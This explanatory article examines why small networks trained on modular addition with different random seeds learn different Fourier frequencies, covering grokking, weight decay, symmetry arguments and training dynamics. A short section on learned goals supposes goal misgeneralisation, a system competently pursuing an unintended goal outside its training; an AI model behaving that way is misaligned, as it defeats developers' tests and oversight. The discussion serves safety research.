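# Why Different Random Seeds Learn Different Algorithms on Small Arithmetic Tasks, and What This Says About Learned Goals

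## What does it mean for two training runs to learn different algorithms?

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, together with a fixed formula that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in thousands of small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. The programmer chooses the examples and the formula but not the procedure that the trained network ends up following, and in a large network nobody can fully work out what that procedure is. Researchers have worked out almost completely how some small networks do simple arithmetic. When they train the same small network again, changing only the random seed, the number that governs the computer's random choices, they often find that the second network reaches the same answers in a different way. It may rely on other internal quantities, or combine its two inputs differently.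 Some runs only memorise the examples.

### The task, and the delay called grokking

Most of this work uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), since 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Hours on a clock work the same way, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

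Experiments usually take p to be a larger prime. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network with p = 113 that later studies keep returning to. It is a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind today's language models. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a row of 113 entries that are all zero except for a 1 in that number's position. The vector for 7 is as far from the vector for 8 as from the vector for 90, so the input doesn't show that numbers have an order or that they wrap around. The network first replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a list of 128 numbers learned during training. Later layers combine the two embeddings and produce 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the prediction.

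With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set, their networks had memorised the training pairs but still got most test pairs wrong. At around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

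In this late jump, called grokking, a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has learned the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They wrote out division modulo 97 as a table, trained a small transformer on half of the entries, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under a thousand steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved for the first hundred thousand steps and took close to a million to catch up. They had turned off weight decay for that run to show how late generalisation can come. On another task, they found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, so weight decay's exact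 role seems to depend on the set-up.

Whether a run has grokked depends partly on the criterion used. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) counts a run as a success if its accuracy on unseen examples ever reaches 70%, and reports a grok rate, the share of runs that succeed within a fixed training budget. On addition modulo 10, ten runs that differed only in their seed all succeeded, but their accuracy on unseen examples jumped at different times, between epochs 320 and 760.

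### What a random seed fixes

Computers produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In a training run, that sequence can determine the initial weights, the split of the examples into training and test sets, and the order in which the training examples arrive. Researchers do not all vary the same ones of these, and the phrase "a different seed" tends to obscure this.

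These studies vary different things between runs, so comparing their results means comparing different experiments. Nanda and colleagues fed the network the entire training set at every step, so the order of examples could not vary between runs. Ootani starts every run from the same pretrained weights, so the seed sets only the train-test split and the order of examples. Power and colleagues drew a new split for each run, whereas Zhong and colleagues report networks that learn different algorithms from one fixed training set when the initial weights or the training settings change.

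The order of training examples alone can greatly affect what a network learns. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 using only 0.3% of the possible questions, and varied only the order of those questions. Two fixed orderings led to 99.5% test accuracy, after 487 and 659 epochs. With the usual reshuffling, the same examples led to 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The ordering also determined the main frequency of the wave-like representation that the successful network built, and that frequency was the same for every seed LeDoux tried. Ordinary shuffling has no such structure, and LeDoux argues that its ordering effects mostly cancel out. Still, the experiment gives reason not to attribute every difference between runs to the initial weights.

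A cleaner design gives each source of randomness its own seed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a separate "shuffle seed" for data order, so two models with the same shuffle seed saw a million training examples in the same order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) uses three seeds for image classifiers: one for the initial weights, one for the data order and one for the random alterations made to the images. In short training runs, varying only one of the three produced just 25–40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. The three separate variances add up to far more than the total, so the total cannot be divided into a share for each source.

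The likely reason is that training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and got nearly as much variability as from all the other sources combined. Grokking is similarly sensitive, even when the seed stays the same. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the machine adds numbers and hence how it rounds them. This switched the outcome between success and failure for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched it for 19 of 100. Neither change detectably shifted the overall grok rate. A finding that seed 7 groks therefore applies to one particular machine, but another laboratory could hope to reproduce the rate over many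 seeds.

### Five levels of sameness

Two trained networks can match or differ in their weights, features, algorithms, answers across the task's whole domain, and off-distribution behaviour (what they do on kinds of input that training did not cover). Networks that differ at one of these levels may still match at the next.

Differences in weights are the easiest to produce, and they reveal very little about whether two networks work alike. Swapping two hidden neurons in the p = 113 network, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. With 512 hidden neurons, reordering alone gives up to 512 factorial versions of the same network, a number with more than a thousand digits. Doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it also preserves the function, if the neuron is of the common type that outputs its input when positive and zero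 otherwise. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes. Separate training runs routinely produce very different weights. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict a simple random sequence. Their weights had almost no similarity, yet in each of them Schiffman isolated a three-dimensional part of the internal activity that was enough to do the task. After a change of coordinates, the contents of these parts matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.99.

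Features are the intermediate quantities a network computes. In modular addition, the important features are waves. The network represents a number r by values such as cos(2πkr/113), where the whole number k is the frequency. Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A network trained with the same set-up but a different seed relied on 40, 44 and 53. The two networks have no frequency in common, but both add correctly, apparently by the same method.

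An algorithm here is the method a network uses to compute its answer. It is more abstract than a circuit, which is the particular set of neurons and weights that carries out the method in one network. For modular addition, the best-known contrast is between two proposed algorithms that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock multiplies wave components so that the two inputs' angles add. The Pizza averages the two inputs' points and determines the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

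It is much harder to say exactly when two algorithms are the same. Identical behaviour is too loose a test, as *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) shows with two programs that find the cheapest way to connect the points of a network. One uses an efficient method and the other tries every possibility, so programmers would not call them the same algorithm even though their outputs match. Requiring identical code is too strict, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in a paper with the same title, argue that no precise line between these extremes fits what people mean. They discuss Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6, keeps the remainder 3, and stops because 3 divides 6. Another version subtracts 6 from 21 repeatedly until it reaches 3, then subtracts 3 from 6, and stops because both numbers are now 3.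 Reasonable people disagree about whether these are two algorithms. The difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction, so the answer depends on how finely one describes the steps.

One way to handle this is to treat sameness as a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations of a network as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They tested a measure of this on a toy task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. On a scale where 1 means that two procedures can't be told apart from the networks' internal representations, the sorting procedures scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting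 against counting scored 0.01. A graded measure seems closer to how people use the word "algorithm" than a yes-or-no test, though this test was made easier by using procedures that the experimenters had planted in the networks.

The distinction between features and algorithms also clarifies universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms. Strong universality requires all networks trained in a similar way to learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality requires only that they share underlying principles, so each network may learn different solutions from a common family. Two networks that add by the same method but use different frequencies satisfy the weak form but not the strong one. Chughtai and colleagues found roughly this pattern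 across a wider class of tasks.

The fourth level compares answers on the whole domain. Modular addition is unusual here because it has only 12,769 questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. Two networks that get every question right give identical answers, whatever their weights, frequencies or algorithms. Their logits may still differ, since one network can give the right answer a wider margin than the other does. A lookup table with 12,769 entries would also give the same answers. Two networks can disagree at this level only if at least one makes mistakes, for example when one run grokked and the other only memorised.

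For the same reason, the fifth level is empty in the usual version of the task. The test pairs are new to the network, but they are drawn at random from the same table as the training pairs, and that table contains every valid question. One could feed in a vector that is half "3" and half "5", but no answer to it would be right or wrong. An off-distribution test requires leaving a whole kind of pair out of training. Suppose the training set contained only pairs whose ordinary sum is below 113. A network could fit it perfectly by taking the remainder of the sum after division by 113, or by adding normally and answering 112 whenever the sum is larger than that. On 60 + 70, the first rule gives 17 and the second gives 112. Such training data underdetermine the rule, because several rules fit them equally well but disagree on other pairs.

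This kind of gap arises in natural language without anyone arranging it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model of the time, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The split is starker still in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), where some sets of training sentences fit two grammatical rules. Across 80 seeds, most models trained on these sets followed a given rule either nearly always or nearly never.

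### Why this matters for learned goals

AI safety researchers worry about the same gap with goals instead of grammatical rules. A learned goal is what a trained system's behaviour aims at across situations, including situations unlike its training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. If a system then acts competently towards the unintended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for it by training agents in more than 100 different ways and placing each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

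Seeds matter here because a developer may train a system once, test it, and trust the result. If the outcome is sensitive to details of the training process, which researchers call path dependence, another run might have passed the same tests but behaved differently in situations nobody had tested. Researchers can see run-to-run differences in unusual detail in networks trained on modular addition, but they can also check every answer those networks give, which no one can do for a deployed system.

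## How does a network add with waves, and which frequencies does each seed use?

Adding two numbers modulo 113 is like adding two rotations. Let each number r stand for r/113 of a full turn. Then adding 60 and 70 gives 130/113 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 17/113, and 17 is 130 modulo 113. The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds this way at several frequencies at once, and the random seed affects which ones.

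### The algorithm, step by step

For a frequency k, the angle between one number and the next is w = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once around the circle in order. With k = 14, they go around fourteen times, so 0 and 1 are far apart. But 0 and 8 are neighbours, because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn.

The network first replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a's point on the circle, and does the same for b. This is easy because the network learns a separate embedding for each number.

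Next the network finds the point at the combined angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights, so this step only takes weighted sums. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the remainder of a + b, so the right answer gets the highest score. The logit for c is a weighted sum of its scores from all the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

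The second step is the hardest for a network because it has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much of each input to pass on, can do some of this multiplication. It scales each input by an amount that itself depends on the inputs, which multiplies two input-dependent quantities. The p = 113 network has four attention heads, which are copies of this mechanism with separate weights. Two of them form products at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite patterns that cancel, and together they strengthen all five key frequencies.

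Neurons can also multiply waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account, using a simpler network with no attention. Each neuron in that network adds two waves, cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. If the neuron then squares the sum, the result contains the term 2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ), which equals cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)). The first part is the wave in a + b that the algorithm needs, but shifted by 2φ. In the trained network, each neuron's output weights follow a wave with twice the phase of its input weights, which cancels this shift. Adding the outputs of many neurons with evenly spread phases cancels most of the unwanted waves.

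He and colleagues prove that the neurons together approximate a "flawed indicator function" for the right answer. It is flawed because squaring also produces smaller peaks at the answers 2a and 2b. They use squaring in the mathematical analysis, while the neurons in their experiments just set negative inputs to zero. The doubled phases appear in those experiments too.

### How strong is the evidence?

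Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a common method for adjusting weights, and a weight decay of 1. They then looked for waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 values has 56 frequencies to consider, because k and 113 − k give the same cosine wave. Only six had a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

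After the embedding, the network computes mostly with the same five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The network produces over 1.4 million logits across all questions and answers, and a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with five fitted numbers, explains 95% of their variance.

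A good fit could still miss something that the network relies on, so the ablations are more convincing. In an ablation, researchers remove part of a network's computation and measure how its performance changes, here using the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing any one of the others did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten key directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network therefore relies on the five waves, and what the fit leaves out seems to be mostly noise. The account of individual neurons is less complete, since 79 of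 them do not fit the single-frequency description so well.

The waves also form long before the network's test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training, once with the key frequencies removed and once with only those frequencies kept. The network did not use the key frequencies while it was memorising the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, even for pairs it had already memorised, but its test loss stayed high. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Four other seeds went through the same phases, though the timing of the later phases varied.

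### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would always pick the right answer, because its wave reaches 1 only at that answer. But for any frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers score cos(2π/113), so the right answer leads by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. For frequency 14, these wrong answers are 8 places away from the right one.

Adding a second wave can lower the scores of these wrong answers. Answers 8 away from the correct one score −0.99 on frequency 35, so their total across the two waves is far below the correct answer's. Answers 16 away still score high on both waves, with 0.99 on frequency 14 and 0.96 on frequency 35. A third wave, at frequency 52, lowers their total because they score −0.65 on it.

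With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5. Answers 16 away from it score 2.59, the sum of 0.994, 0.962, 0.341, 0.945 and −0.651 for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 respectively. That is 2.41 below the right answer, the smallest gap for any of the 112 wrong answers. The next smallest gap is 2.61, for answers 22 away.

This matters because the network needs large weights to produce large logits. A gap of g between two logits makes the higher-scoring answer e^g times as probable as the other, so making the right answer 100 times as probable as its closest rival takes a gap of about 4.6. A single wave would need a height of nearly 3,000 to produce that gap, whereas five waves need a height of about 1.9 each. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training with it should favour several small waves over one very large one.

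How many frequencies are enough? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate this by treating the frequencies as random picks of equal weight. If m is the number of frequencies, their formula guarantees a lead of more than δm over every wrong answer with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

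With ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p. For p = 113 the logarithm is 4.7, so five frequencies would have at least an even chance of giving a lead of 0.78. The main network's five do much better. The derivation relies on rough approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic. But the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to 4,999.

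### What changes with the seed

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more runs that differed from the main run only in their seed. All four used Fourier multiplication. In each, removing the key frequencies made the network worse than chance, and removing all the others improved it. The number of key frequencies and their values varied between runs.

| Run | Key frequencies, with strengths | Test loss | Smallest gap |
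|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14 (44), 35 (42), 41 (45), 42 (67), 52 (64) | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 132 |
| Seed 1 | 2 (146), 9 (49), 19 (59), 31 (97) | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 135 |
| Seed 2 | 40 (90), 44 (326), 53 (179) | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 131 |
| Seed 3 | 31 (154), 45 (75), 49 (46), 52 (70) | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 135 |
| Seed 4 | 17 (66), 32 (68), 42 (99), 51 (116) | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 135 |

The strengths in brackets are the wave heights that Nanda and colleagues measured in the neurons' output, averaged over sine and cosine. The last column is calculated from those heights by repeating the sum above with each wave multiplied by its strength. It shows the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, in the same arbitrary units for every run.

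The five networks use different sets of waves, at different heights, but their smallest gaps are nearly the same. With equal weights, seed 2's three frequencies would leave a smallest gap of only 0.55, less than a quarter of the main network's 2.41. But its waves are much taller, and after weighting, its smallest gap nearly matches the main network's. The closest rivals contribute most of the loss, so runs with similar losses should have similar gaps.

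The five runs show no sign that some frequencies are more likely than others. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each appear in two runs, which is about as many repeats as random picks would produce. In a much larger sample, McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention from 100,000 seeds on addition modulo 89 and modulo 91, and each frequency appeared about equally often, roughly 10,000 times. But when the modulus was 66, which has the small factors 2, 3 and 11, they found that frequencies sharing a factor with the modulus appeared more often.

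The combinations are less random than the individual frequencies. In the runs modulo 91 that used frequency 2, frequencies 1 and 4 were less common than usual. This makes sense because a wrong answer that nearly completes a whole number of turns at frequency 2 also nearly does so at frequency 4, so adding frequency 4 does little to lower that answer's score. Which frequencies a particular run uses depends largely on the initial weights, as the next section explains.

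### What the seed does not decide

Some networks use every possible frequency, so the seed doesn't select a subset. He et al. trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. Another seed might change which neurons use which frequencies.

Architecture seems to explain why some networks learn every frequency and others only a few. He et al. feed one-hot vectors straight into a single layer of neurons, and McCracken et al. also found that such networks learn every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons cut the number to a few, and McCracken et al. do not know why. Covering every frequency gives the largest possible margin, so the networks with embeddings learn a worse solution, at least by that measure.

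The number of key frequencies also depends on training settings. Nanda and colleagues tried other moduli, other amounts of training data and a two-layer transformer. All the networks that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of Fourier multiplication, with two to five key frequencies. They also replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Networks with 20% dropout had eight or nine key frequencies, and the formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in their logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation, though they think these networks may simply have needed more training.

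The number of neurons a network uses for the computation also depends more on the training method than on the seed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, which are methods for calculating how much to change each weight. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm. With a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When they changed only the size of the training signal, making it equal for every neuron in that layer, the number rose to about 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Across five seeds with the standard rule, the share of neurons in use when the network grokked ranged only from 59% to 67%.

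### Six retrainings in November 2026

A more recent replication compares seeds in more detail than their lists of frequencies show. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, returned to Nanda and colleagues' main network and asked how closely its neurons approximate exact multiplication. Training uses only 113 points on each frequency's circle. Fuentes and colleagues moved the inputs smoothly around and off the circle and measured how the network's output for that frequency moved.

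Under exact multiplication of points on a circle, if an input traces a tiny circle, so does the output, and the size of the Beltrami coefficient is zero. A value of 0.39 means that the tiny circle becomes an ellipse a little over twice as long as it is wide, and a value above 1 means that the map also mirrors it. The median across the five key frequencies fell from 0.94 before training to 0.39 afterwards, when the medians for the individual frequencies lay between 0.30 and 0.45. So although the trained network answers all 12,769 questions correctly, it only roughly approximates multiplication at inputs between the points it was trained on.

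Fuentes and colleagues then analysed six new runs with the same architecture and settings but different seeds. From each they took the five frequencies with the largest waves in the embedding:

| Run | Selected frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 23, 35, 39 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 15, 27, 38 |
| 3 | 9, 18, 27, 53, 55 |
| 4 | 11, 25, 32, 40, 49 |
| 5 | 9, 34, 37, 38, 55 |
| 6 | 7, 11, 35, 41, 43 |

No frequency appears in more than two runs. Eight appear in two, close to the six or seven expected if the runs picked frequencies at random. The distortion is still usually similar, with a median that again fell between 0.30 and 0.45 for 22 of the 30 frequencies. Different seeds seem to build similarly imperfect multipliers at different frequencies.

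This is moderate evidence for a shared pattern. Outside contributors supplied two of the six runs without the saved networks, so nobody can recheck those measurements from the weights. In the main network, 3 of 20 randomly chosen pairs of directions had distortion about as low as the key frequencies, and Fuentes and colleagues did not repeat that comparison in the new runs. Distortion also seems to be a poor guide to performance. In a copy of the main network saved midway through grokking, it had almost no correlation with the right answer's lead on individual questions.

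Four of the 30 frequencies had median distortions above 0.90, the highest being 1.75 for frequency 43 in the sixth run. The selection rule may explain some of these exceptions. It always takes five frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' four extra seeds used only three or four each, so some of the selected waves may be present in the embedding but barely used by later layers. This is true of frequency 31 in the main network, which has a median distortion of 1.22. Removing the exceptional frequencies one at a time and measuring the loss would show whether the new networks rely on them.

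## Why does the seed decide the frequencies?

Retraining the p = 113 network with a new seed usually gives it new frequencies, and over many retrainings no frequency comes up much more often than the others. A symmetry of the addition table explains why every frequency has the same chance, but whether a particular run ends up with 14 and 35 or with 40 and 44 depends on how small differences in the initial weights grow during training.

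### Relabelling the numbers

If we multiply every number in the addition table modulo 113, including the answers, by a fixed whole number u from 1 to 112 and reduce modulo 113, we get the same table with its rows and columns in a different order. With u = 59, for example, 1 becomes 59, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 64, so the entry 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 59 + 5 = 64, which is also correct. Every entry stays correct because ua + ub = u(a + b), and no two numbers become the same number because 113 is prime.

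Relabelling does change a network's frequencies. Suppose a network represents r by the wave cos(2πkr/113). If it receives ur wherever it used to receive r, the wave becomes cos(2πkur/113), which has frequency ku. With u = 59, frequency 14 becomes 14 × 59 = 826, which is 35 modulo 113. Frequency 42 becomes 105, which gives the same cosine wave as 8. The main network's frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 35, 31, 46, 8 and 17. Reordering the rows of the network's embedding and its output weights makes this change without retraining.

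Imagine two training runs, an original and a relabelled one. The relabelled run starts from the original's initial weights, reordered in this way, and trains on relabelled versions of the same training pairs. Apart from rounding, both runs do the same arithmetic at every step, so the relabelled run ends as a relabelled copy of the original. If the original relies on frequency 14, the copy relies on 35.

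The two starting points are also equally probable if two conditions hold. First, the initial weights must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the numbers doesn't change the probability of any set of weights. This is true if the computer draws the weights for every number independently from the same distribution. Second, the training pairs must be chosen at random. Frequencies 14 and 35 are then equally likely to appear in a trained network. The same is true of all 56 frequencies because, modulo a prime, some u turns any given frequency into any other. If runs have five key frequencies on average, each frequency appears in about 9% of runs. The learning rate and weight decay can change that average, but they can't favour one frequency. This argument predicts the near-equal counts that McCracken and colleagues found over 100,000 seeds modulo 89.

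The argument breaks down for a composite modulus. Modulo 12, multiplying by 2 sends both 1 and 7 to 2, so it doesn't preserve the table. Only the multipliers 1, 5, 7 and 11 do, and they can swap frequencies 1 and 5 but leave 2, 3, 4 and 6 unchanged. At frequency 2, the numbers 0 and 6 also land on the same point of the circle, so they can't be told apart using that wave alone. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) left composite moduli out of its main results for this reason. With a composite modulus, symmetry allows the frequencies to have unequal chances but doesn't require it. McCracken and colleagues found near-equal counts across frequencies modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, but unequal ones modulo 66.

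### What relabelling cannot undo

Counting shows that the seeds do not all learn the same network with the numbers renamed. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. The multipliers u and 113 − u have the same effect on frequencies, so the 112 multipliers give only 56 different relabellings. One of these changes nothing. None of the others maps a set of five onto itself, because each moves the frequencies in cycles of equal length, and that length divides 56 but not 5. The sets of five therefore fall into classes of exactly 56, which gives 3,819,816 / 56 = 68,211 classes.

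Two networks whose frequencies belong to the same class can be copies of each other with the numbers relabelled. With equal weights, the relabelled set of 8, 17, 31, 35 and 46 has the same smallest gap as the main network's set, 2.41, but at answers 29 places from the right one instead of 16. The set 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 belongs to another class, and its smallest gap is only 0.085 however the numbers are relabelled. Its waves would need heights of about 54, instead of 1.9, to make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable one.

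Symmetry makes the 56 sets within a class equally likely, but it does not determine how likely one class is compared with another. Individual frequencies can therefore look random even when some combinations are more common than others. For example, McCracken and colleagues found a shortage of frequencies 1 and 4 alongside 2 modulo 91. Multiplying by 2 turns the pair 1 and 2 into the pair 2 and 4, so if training disfavours one of these pairs, it must disfavour the other equally.

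### The competition inside each neuron

A single run is easiest to follow in the simple network that He and colleagues analysed, which feeds one-hot vectors straight into one layer of neurons. Before training, a neuron's input and output weights are random, so both contain waves of every frequency. By the end of training, one frequency accounts for nearly all of both. He and colleagues describe this change as a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its initial heights and phases in that neuron.

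For a given frequency, let α be the height of the wave in the input weights and β its height in the output weights. Their phases are φ and ψ. In trained networks the output phase is twice the input phase, so He and colleagues track the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the phases match in this way. While all the weights are still small, the three quantities change approximately as follows:

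dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

The factor cos D is 1 when the phases match, so both waves grow at full speed. It is zero when the phases are a quarter-turn apart and negative beyond that, where the waves shrink until their phases have moved closer. When α and β start equal, the third equation always moves D towards zero, and does so faster when the waves are taller. A frequency that starts tall and well aligned therefore grows early, and as it gets taller, it grows and aligns faster.

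Small head starts become large because growth is faster than exponential. As the waves grow, α approaches √2 times β. With this ratio and aligned phases, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency's wave starts 10% taller than another's, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, and the first is 11 times as tall. Under exponential growth, the difference would have stayed at 10%.

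None of the three equations for one frequency involves any other frequency. So, at least until the weights become large, the frequencies compete only in how fast they grow, and none affects another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces this independence to the data. If the first input is fixed at x, adding it shifts every possible second input by x places around the table. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. As a result, when the training set is the complete table, the part of an update that comes from one frequency goes back into the same frequency. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the table, whereas He and colleagues had started by describing the weights as waves. The derivation explains why training sorts the weights by frequency instead of by some other pattern.

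He and colleagues prove a precise version of the lottery for neurons in which all frequencies start at the same height. With high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, in a time roughly proportional to log p / (p × initial height). The proof assumes that neurons square their input, the initial weights are very small, and training uses the complete table and proceeds in infinitesimally small steps. Because the heights start equal, the proof establishes the role of phase but not of height. The evidence for the role of height is the equations and a simulation in which He and colleagues varied both initial height and misalignment. Waves that started tall and well aligned were the largest after 10,000 steps.

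The proof's assumptions do not fully match ordinary training. He and colleagues found that squaring each neuron's input often makes training unstable, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest and dominate the output. In their main experiment, neurons instead set negative inputs to zero. If such a neuron starts with a single frequency k, small waves also appear at other multiples of k, and the push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r². The frequencies are then no longer fully independent, though one still dominates. When some pairs are held out for testing, each neuron carries a mixture of frequencies while the network memorises the training pairs, and weight decay later removes the weaker ones.

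Even if chance decides which frequency each neuron learns, the set of frequencies across the whole network can be predictable. This is why all 11 frequencies were present in the 512-neuron network modulo 23. By symmetry, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the 11. If the neurons' outcomes are independent, a frequency gets about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency gets none is less than one in 10²⁰, so practically no seed would leave a frequency out.

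### Why do some networks keep only a few?

The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for Nanda and colleagues' network. It also has 512 neurons, so each of the 56 frequencies would get about nine neurons, and all 56 would appear in more than 99% of runs. The actual network relied on five. Its neurons can't have settled on frequencies independently, and one obvious link between them is the embedding they all share.

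A preference for wide margins doesn't explain the small number of frequencies either, at least under the standard theory. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a network's margin as the right answer's smallest lead over a wrong answer on any question, after scaling the weights to a fixed overall size. They prove that for a single layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons and the complete addition table, every network with the largest possible margin uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, with each active neuron using only one. They also rely on an earlier theorem, which shows that the networks that minimise the training objective approach the largest possible margin if the penalty on large weights is tiny.

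For a fixed total wave height, using all 56 frequencies equally gives the largest guaranteed lead over the wrong answers. Averaged over the 112 wrong answers, a wave of height 1 puts the right answer ahead by 113/112, whatever its frequency. The smallest lead can't exceed the average, so no choice of waves can guarantee more than 113/112 per unit of height. Using all 56 frequencies at height 1 reaches this limit, because every wrong answer is then exactly 56.5 behind, and 56.5/56 equals 113/112. The main network's five frequencies, at equal heights, guarantee only 2.41/5, or 0.48 per unit.

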